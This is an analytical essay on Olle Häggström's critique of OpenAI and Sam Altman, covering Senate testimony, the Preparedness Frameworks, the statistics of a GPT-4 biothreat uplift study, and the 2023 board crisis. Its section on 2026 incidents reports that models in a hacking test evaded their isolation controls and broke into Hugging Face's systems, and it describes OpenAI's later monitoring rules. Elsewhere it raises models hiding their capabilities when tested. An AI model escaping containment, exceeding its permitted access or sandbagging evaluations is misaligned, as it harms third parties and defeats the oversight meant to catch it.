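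In September 2024 two more former insiders testified before a US Senate subcommittee. William Saunders, who had done safety research at OpenAI, said he had thought there was at least a 10% chance of something catastrophically dangerous within about three years, and did not feel comfortable working for a company that failed to take this seriously. Helen Toner, who had lost her board seat in the crisis, addressed the companies' argument that the science is too young for regulation. In her paraphrase, the companies admit that they cannot tell when their systems will become smarter than people or how to prevent massive harm, and then ask the public to trust decisions driven by profit and competition.

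In *Some cheerful notes on the US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI*, Häggström wrote that none of this was new to him, but that he was glad to hear it said in the Senate. The audience cheered him most. In May 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal had mistaken Altman's old warning about the end of humanity for one about jobs, but now he understood the issue. The other two witnesses, who worked mainly on present harms such as bias and disinformation, agreed with Toner and Saunders that companies should not regulate themselves.

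Saunders's 10% is a personal estimate, and people who resign over safety are not a random sample of the staff. Toner argues, without relying on anyone's estimate, that if the science is too immature to support regulation, it can't support the companies' assurances either.

### The Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In each document, the company commits to testing its models for dangerous capabilities and taking precautions that depend on the results. OpenAI would grade each frontier model as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act autonomously. The model's overall grade would be the highest of the four. This is sensible, because an average would hide a catastrophic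 risk in one area if the model were harmless in the other three.

Häggström gave a video lecture on OpenAI's framework in January 2024, and said his approach owed much to Mowshowitz. The following month he called such rules very welcome while no government had any, and considered all four risk areas indispensable. But he judged the framework "way too lax to reliably protect us from global catastrophe", and wanted a state, or preferably an intergovernmental body, to do the monitoring. He was harsher about Anthropic's policy, writing in a footnote that it was so far from stringent that the word "responsible" in its name was Orwellian.

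In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the framework with a new *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels instead of four. A model rated High could significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and needs adequate safeguards before release. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated Critical could open up an entirely new route to such harm, and needs safeguards during development too. Until OpenAI has specified those safeguards, it is to "halt further development".

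The new version is stricter about AI that improves itself, which now has its own category, but looser elsewhere. OpenAI dropped persuasion, one of the areas Häggström had called indispensable, and now deals with it through its usage policies. It also moved autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to a list of subjects for further research. For someone who mainly fears an AI with goals of its own, that move makes the framework worse. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that the rules cover only specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure.

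The most contested addition is a clause on rivals. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, if it admits the change publicly, and if it stays more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) described the change more broadly. It reported that OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk, and would now consider releasing even a model with critical risk if a competitor had already released a similar one. Fortune found experts divided over the new framework, and several praised OpenAI for publishing it at all.

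Even so, the clause lets the race between labs weaken OpenAI's safety rules. Once a rival has released a dangerous model, each further release adds less to the total danger, so the first condition becomes easier to meet just as the situation gets worse. The third condition keeps OpenAI more careful than the least careful lab but sets no fixed minimum standard.

OpenAI's leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or a designee, makes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse a decision, which is a real check, but the committee is part of the company, so Häggström's main reason for wanting a public authority still applies.

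### The biological-threat study

The fourth document, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), concerns Häggström's own field, statistics. It describes an experiment with 50 biology experts and 50 students. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. The experts who had GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone answered five questions, one for each stage of making and releasing a biological weapon, and graders who did not know who had used GPT-4 scored the answers out of ten.

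| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of ten | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift".

Häggström praised the study as interesting and important, but thought the concern with statistical significance was backwards. Such a test can raise a false alarm by finding an effect that does not exist (a type I error), or it can miss an effect that does exist (a type II error). Significance testing limits false alarms. At the usual 5% level, a useless model would appear useful in at most one study in twenty. This suits ordinary science, where researchers build careers on discoveries and journals would otherwise fill up with spurious ones. In a safety test, a false alarm does relatively little harm, while a miss might lead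 a company to release something catastrophic. Häggström therefore wanted to put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the risk is negligible. He also found it far-fetched to start by assuming that GPT-4, which is useful for so much else, would be of no use at all to a bioterrorist.

This matters in practice because the study was too small to support the words "at most". Suppose GPT-4 raises scores by half a standard deviation, enough to lift an average participant above about 69% of those without it. With 25 people in each arm, a two-sided test at the 5% level would detect that effect only about 40% of the time. OpenAI used one-sided tests, which are more sensitive, but it also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the chance of detection would be about one in five. Even if both arms had averaged the same score, the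 95% margin of error on the difference would have been more than half a standard deviation either way.

Marcus raised a related objection, arguing that the Bonferroni correction guards against searching many comparisons until one looks significant by chance, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction. Marcus also pointed out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the level of concern, against one of the 25 without it. That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because chance alone would split five successes at least that unevenly in GPT-4's favour about 17% of the time.

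Häggström's post does not mention that OpenAI had largely conceded his main point. The company wrote that misses may be much worse than false alarms when testing a model's risks, and that researchers should choose their statistical methods accordingly. It also listed many limits of the study, including the small sample, the five-hour sessions and GPT-4's lack of tools such as web browsing. His criticism is therefore fair to the headline finding but less fair to the report as a whole. His alternative also requires deciding how large an effect would be too large, because no experiment can show that a risk is exactly zero. Neither he nor OpenAI set such a threshold.

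His second worry was that the study could serve as "a miniature training camp for potential bioterrorists". He thought the probability low but the possible harm enormous, and noted that screening for criminal records cannot catch everyone. OpenAI had also based each task on a different process and a different biological agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into one weapon, and kept the sample small partly to limit how many people it exposed. Given these precautions, and OpenAI's finding that step-by-step methods were already easy to find online, the worry is a minor one for this study.

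Häggström's two objections also conflict. To detect an effect of half a standard deviation 80% of the time, OpenAI would have needed about 64 people per arm, or 256 in all. Häggström anticipated this and asked the company not to expose more young biologists. He proposed simply not deploying, or even building, a model that might cause a catastrophe. This resolves the conflict only by giving up on the model, and it offers little guidance to a regulator who has to judge models that already exist.

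Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, stressed that the experiment measured access to information, not the ability to make a weapon. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study in which people carried out a complex laboratory procedure, because describing a threat is much easier than producing one. For tasks done on a computer, the effect is no longer in doubt. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices up to 13 hours for the hardest problems, and those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed the comparison. These were newer models, so the result does not show that GPT-4 was dangerous, but it supports Häggström's warning against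 taking comfort from an inconclusive study.

OpenAI has since moved towards his view of the burden of proof. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, it rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding which safeguards are sufficient. It later rated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. *Risky Business*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that also works on biological threats, explains that this rating means OpenAI saw a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices.

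### The incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face incident, which helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown, began as a safety test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was measuring its models' hacking skills and had reduced their safeguards to see everything they could do. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but they got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its systems and of OpenAI's research systems.

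OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had focused its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, and had not covered every training run and test in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring for all such training and testing of its stronger models, which takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff cannot rule out a serious alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

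The same post disclosed that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI had expected to revise its rules before any model reached that level, but Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that it had not yet done so. OpenAI paused many tasks on Astra but continued those that met its new security requirements, while preparing the model for release with stronger safeguards.

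These events support Häggström's judgement that the framework was too lax. Most of its safeguards applied at release, but the models escaped during internal testing. OpenAI itself concluded that it needed to go beyond the framework. In November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which set out safeguards for every stage from research to release, beginning with isolating models while researchers work on them. Häggström's advice not to build such systems is also more forceful here than it was for the biology study, because this time the test itself caused the damage.

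But the public knows much of this because OpenAI published it. The company deserves only modest credit for disclosing the break-in at another firm, which it could hardly have kept quiet. It deserves more for disclosing the gaps in its monitoring, which outsiders would have had trouble discovering. The pause also shows that OpenAI's 2023 promise of growing caution was not empty, though the comparison with ExxonMobil had implied it might be. However, the pause came after the models had already broken into another company's systems, and it lasted two weeks.

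## What does he hold against Sam Altman, and does the record bear it out?

Häggström accuses Altman of telling different audiences different things, of scheming his way back into OpenAI after the board dismissed him, and of risking everyone's life without their consent. He argues the last point at length in a separate manuscript, but gives the board crisis only one sentence in a footnote.

### A forked tongue

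Two weeks after Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, Häggström discussed the hearing in *Kvartal*, under a headline that means "OpenAI's CEO speaks with a forked tongue". He granted that Altman had spoken with feeling about the risks and about OpenAI's responsible way of handling them. But he compared the testimony with a remark Altman made in a panel discussion in 2015, shortly before OpenAI was founded. Altman said that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", though some great companies would come first (English wording from Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman*). Häggström thought this cynicism described OpenAI's business at least as well as the testimony did. The company tried to stop its models from making racist remarks or explaining how to commit crimes, failed repeatedly, and released them anyway.

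The remark is weak evidence of double talk, because Altman said much the same in earnest that year. In a blog post quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Senator Blumenthal read that sentence out at the hearing, so Altman was not hiding it. Altman's answer is stronger evidence, because when Blumenthal supposed that he had been thinking of jobs, he talked about jobs. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records that he named his worst fear, that the industry would do significant harm to the world, only after another witness, Gary Marcus, pointed out that he hadn't. Altman did sign the one-sentence statement on extinction, which came out the day after Häggström's article.

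Altman's record on regulation fits the charge better. At a Senate hearing in 2023, he proposed that a new agency license the most capable AI models. In May 2025, at a Senate hearing on competitiveness, he said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous" for the industry, according to a summary quoted by Mowshowitz (2025) in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". By September 2026 he was welcoming a federal safety framework, as Revell (2026) reported in *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future*. He may have changed his mind, but the position he took at each Senate hearing suited that hearing.

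### The silence about extinction

In August 2025 Häggström reviewed *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, and found it boring. He had hoped to understand Altman's inner world, especially his view of existential risk. In 2023 Altman had spoken repeatedly of "lights out for all of us" as the worst case. After the board crisis he became, in Häggström's words, "suddenly very quiet" about it. Häggström asked, without claiming to know, whether Altman had found new evidence that AI was safe or had realised that such talk was bad for business.

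Altman's tone had changed. In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" he wrote that the takeoff had started. He listed alignment among the problems to solve, but Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that Altman was trying to convince readers that everything would be fine. The whole public debate had also moved on from the end of the world to work, school and birthday parties, according to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026). That makes Altman's silence less remarkable, though other companies had the same commercial reason to keep quiet.

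The silence did not last. In November 2025 OpenAI warned of "potentially catastrophic" risks from superintelligence, as Outlook Business reported. In April 2026, after a Molotov cocktail attack on his home, Altman wrote that fear of AI was justified. In September he named two ways AI progress "could go very badly" (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*): losing control of alignment and concentrating too much power.

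On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Altman wrote that if building superintelligence meant people losing control of what happens to them, OpenAI would prefer not to build it at all. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) sarcastically implied that Altman could do something about it himself.

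These statements rule out one of Häggström's two explanations, because Altman would hardly have written them if he had found evidence that the danger was over. Business caution and the general loss of interest in the subject both remain possible, and nothing Altman has published shows which is correct.

### A warning about 2025

In a January 2025 blog post called "Reflections", Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year, and that the company was beginning to aim for superintelligence. Häggström called this alarming. He took Altman to mean that AI would begin improving itself "this very year", and warned that governments, above all the American one, might be quickly running out of time to intervene.

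Häggström read too much into the post. Altman gave 2025 as the year for agents at work, not for self-improvement, and said only that everyone would see what OpenAI saw "in the next few years". In a November 2026 report, METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. So the feedback loop Häggström feared seems to have begun, but later than he expected, and the evidence comes from Anthropic rather than OpenAI.

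Governments had more time than he feared, since Washington could still restrict Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But he was right that they had little time to waste. If the doubled pace holds, AI will progress as much on such tasks in the two years a law might take to pass as it used to in four.

### The board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board defended its decision in a later memo, discussed in the forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. Brockman resigned in solidarity with Altman. The interim chief executive, Mira Murati, pushed for Altman's return, and after two days the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. More than 700 of the 770 employees threatened to quit, according to the University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between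 AI 'doomers' and 'boomers'*. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, was among them. By 22 November Altman was back, and two of the directors who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, gave up their seats.

Häggström wrote in a footnote in September 2024 that Toner had lost her seat through Altman's "Machiavellean" manoeuvres during the board crisis. The post was his first under the blog's label for Altman since 2 November 2023, before the crisis. In *Nobeldagen! Nu med AI-tema!* ("Nobel Day! Now with an AI theme!"), Häggström (2024) introduced a *Kvartal* article about the intrigue that had led to the present dangerous situation. It involved Elon Musk and Google's co-founder Larry Page as well as Altman, Toner and Sutskever, so it went well beyond the board crisis.

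The best evidence for the footnote comes from the weeks before the dismissal. Toner had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. According to a New York Times report of December 2023, Altman then told other directors that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, which McCauley called absolutely false. OpenAI replied that Altman remembered the conversations differently. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in a comment under Mowshowitz's *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend*, Sutskever was in a Slack channel where executives discussed Toner. About two days before the dismissal, he saw them write that the company needed to cut its ties to effective altruism, a movement Toner and McCauley had links to.

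The evidence about the five days is thinner. According to *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024), Toner left as part of the negotiations over Altman's return. Altman had great leverage, but much of it came from employees who had their own reasons to want him back, including a planned sale of their shares. He has said he was ready to move on until the executives decided to fight and the board called him on the Saturday. In "Reflections" he described the episode as a failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included. In *OpenAI #10*, Mowshowitz objected to this mild account, pointing to the deadlines Altman had publicly set for the board. Altman did bargain hard, but he had just lost his job, and doing so was not in itself Machiavellian.

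### Was the board right about his candour?

Toner gave her reasons in an interview in May 2024. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she said the board learned about ChatGPT on Twitter and accused Altman of giving the directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* of a "toxic culture of lying". The new board denied this charge, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. Two of the new board's members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, answered that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model that was already available.

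An email exhibit from Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn away from its non-profit origins, makes that answer less convincing. Altman sent the email, which the programmer Simon Willison published, to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. He told the directors that he wanted to release a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so before a competitor did, partly because it would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". So on at least that occasion, Altman did consult his board about releasing a model no stronger than one OpenAI already sold.

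The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for OpenAI and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the board had acted within its discretion, and that his conduct did not require his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision. This agrees with the memo that Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, sent to staff at the time, which described a breakdown in communication (DeepLearning.AI's *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* includes it). Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back. Even so, the review's findings do not clear him of the charge that he was less than candid.

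Sutskever supported that charge under oath. In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, he confirmed that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of pitting executives against one another. He also said that most of the screenshots had come from Murati, that the board had rushed the process, and that he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge.

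In April 2026 *The New Yorker* published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, a long investigation by Farrow and Marantz. It described secret memos from Sutskever, and Semafor reported that the two had also seen memos from Dario Amodei. *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the article, says Sutskever told a director that he did not think Altman was the person "who should have his finger on the button". *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) notes that many of the article's witnesses were anonymous and that Altman called the article incendiary. AI Directory reports that Altman, in his reply, admitted mistakes in the 2023 dispute, including avoiding conflict.

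These accounts partly depend on one another. Sutskever relied on Murati, the directors relied partly on Sutskever, and *The New Yorker* relied on Sutskever's memos. Amodei wrote separately, but he now runs OpenAI's main rival. Still, several senior people who worked closely with Altman distrusted him before they had anything to gain from saying so in public, and he has conceded part of the criticism. There is a strong case that he was not candid with his board, but only a weak one that the board dismissed him to stop a dangerous AI.

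The failure of the dismissal matters more to Häggström's larger argument than who was right in the quarrel. In June 2023 Altman had said it was important that the board could fire him. Five months later it did, but he was back within a week after staff and investors objected. A safeguard that staff and investors can overturn will not restrain a company in a race.

### The taxi and the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a thought experiment. You are in the back seat of a taxi with your two closest family members when a bridge ahead begins to open for a ship. The driver asks whether to try to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car, and you of course decline.

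Häggström then turns to Altman, who was deciding in August 2025 whether to release GPT-5, and gives three differences between his case and the taxi driver's. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that a new AI model causes a catastrophe. Far more is at stake, both in how the model might benefit people and in the eight billion lives that could be lost. Altman, unlike the driver, also doesn't ask the people he would put at risk. Häggström thinks each difference gives Altman a stronger duty than the driver to hold back.

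The lack of consent clearly counts against a release. An unknown probability might be far below 1%, so it counts against a release only if the developer has the burden of proof. The larger benefits count in Altman's favour. Suppose each passenger has 40 years left to live. A 1% risk of death then shortens each passenger's life by nearly five months on average, and jumping the bridge to save five minutes would be worth it only if the risk were below about one in four million. If an AI model gave everyone an extra year of life, a risk of up to about 2.4% would be worth taking by the same calculation.

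Häggström accepts that everyone imposes small risks on others. He would not object to a one in 10³⁰ chance that GPT-5 ends civilisation, because crossing a street may well carry a greater one. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". But he does not argue that this alone rules out the release, because multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses leads to paradoxes that decision theorists have not resolved.

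The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term *Faust parameter* for the highest probability of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Häggström says only that his is far below the current risk, which he puts "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". He doesn't give a separate figure for the risk from GPT-5, and it is unclear whether his estimate covers one release or AI development as a whole.

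He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If each release carries a 2% risk, humanity's chance of survival falls below half after 35 releases, since 0.98³⁵ is about 0.49. This assumes that the risks are independent. If the 2% mostly reflects doubt about whether alignment is hard, a run of safe releases is some evidence that it isn't hard, and the cumulative risk grows more slowly.

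Häggström wants developers to show before release that the risk is small, and argues that their tests cannot show this. No finite set of tests covers everything a model will meet in use. A model clever enough to recognise a test may hide what it can do, so testers have to trust the model before they can trust the results. Testing also exposes the testers to the model before anyone knows whether it is safe. OpenAI's models escaped during a test in 2026, which bears out this last point.

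OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the day after the date on the manuscript. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* describes a model clearly better than its predecessors at coding and writing, and a backlash from users. No catastrophe followed, but that is weak evidence against Häggström, because even with a 10% risk of catastrophe, nine in ten such releases would end well. METR's tests are stronger evidence, since they led METR to judge GPT-5 unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating AI research, copying itself or sabotaging its developers. The taxi example therefore suits the models he expected better than GPT-5.

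### Consent, and the cost of waiting

Häggström does not think medicine's strict rule of informed consent carries over to AI, because technological progress would stop if every person could veto a project that affects everyone. Without that veto, however, some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed about it. He says none of this exists today. He wants such consent even if the AI proves safe, because the companies' plans would transform work and society anyway.

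Altman has accepted much of this in principle. In May 2023 he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* that people everywhere should democratically set the limits within which AI operates, but admitted they did not know how to design a mechanism for this. Two years later OpenAI released GPT-5 without such a mechanism. Häggström's charge is strongest here because he holds Altman to a standard Altman set.

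If AI could cure diseases, people would die because of a delay. The investor Vinod Khosla, in *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that misplaced concern about existential risk was impeding the chance to expand human potential. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. A modest improvement in safety could achieve that if the risk is 20%, but no improvement could if the risk is only 0.5%. The objection therefore holds only for someone who thinks that the risk is small or that a delay would barely reduce it.

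### One man and the race

If the race compels every lab to act as it does, as it can in the two-lab example, blaming one chief executive explains little. Häggström's own account of the labs' motives supports this, because it doesn't depend on Altman's character. He suggests four motives: the thought that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway, the belief that humanity is better off if one's own company gets there first, a macho confidence that "we can handle it", and short-term commercial incentives. He traces OpenAI's founding partly to distrust of DeepMind, and the founding of Anthropic and xAI to distrust of OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said publicly in September 2026 that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives".

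Häggström answers that explaining a behaviour does not automatically excuse it. He was blunter in July 2025, when Altman posted on Twitter that a new model had finished his little coding project in five minutes and that he was not sure how he felt about it. Häggström replied on another platform that if Altman feared his next machine might damage the world, the right response was to "NOT BUILD THAT GODDAMN MACHINE". The reply was conditional, but Altman has stated that fear often enough for it to apply to him. In this particular post, he may only have been expressing what any programmer feels when a program outdoes them.

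This demand is morally sound, because nobody has to run a frontier lab, but it is not enough to end the race. Häggström himself writes in the manuscript that telling the companies to stop will probably not be enough without strict regulation, first in the United States and soon afterwards through binding international agreements.

Altman's character still matters because the race does not determine all his decisions. Competition did not force him to let his board learn about ChatGPT from Twitter. In the October 2022 email, he was trying to deprive rivals of funding, which went beyond keeping up with them. In *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, Marcus asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. One can answer no without believing that a different chief executive would have stopped the race.

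By November 2026 Altman had accepted Häggström's demand in a conditional form, agreeing that OpenAI should not build a superintelligence if doing so means losing control. He called this a commitment that every frontier lab should be willing to make. The two still disagree about who decides whether the condition holds. Altman's commitment leaves that judgment to OpenAI, and he has still not asked the people who would be put at risk whether they accept it.
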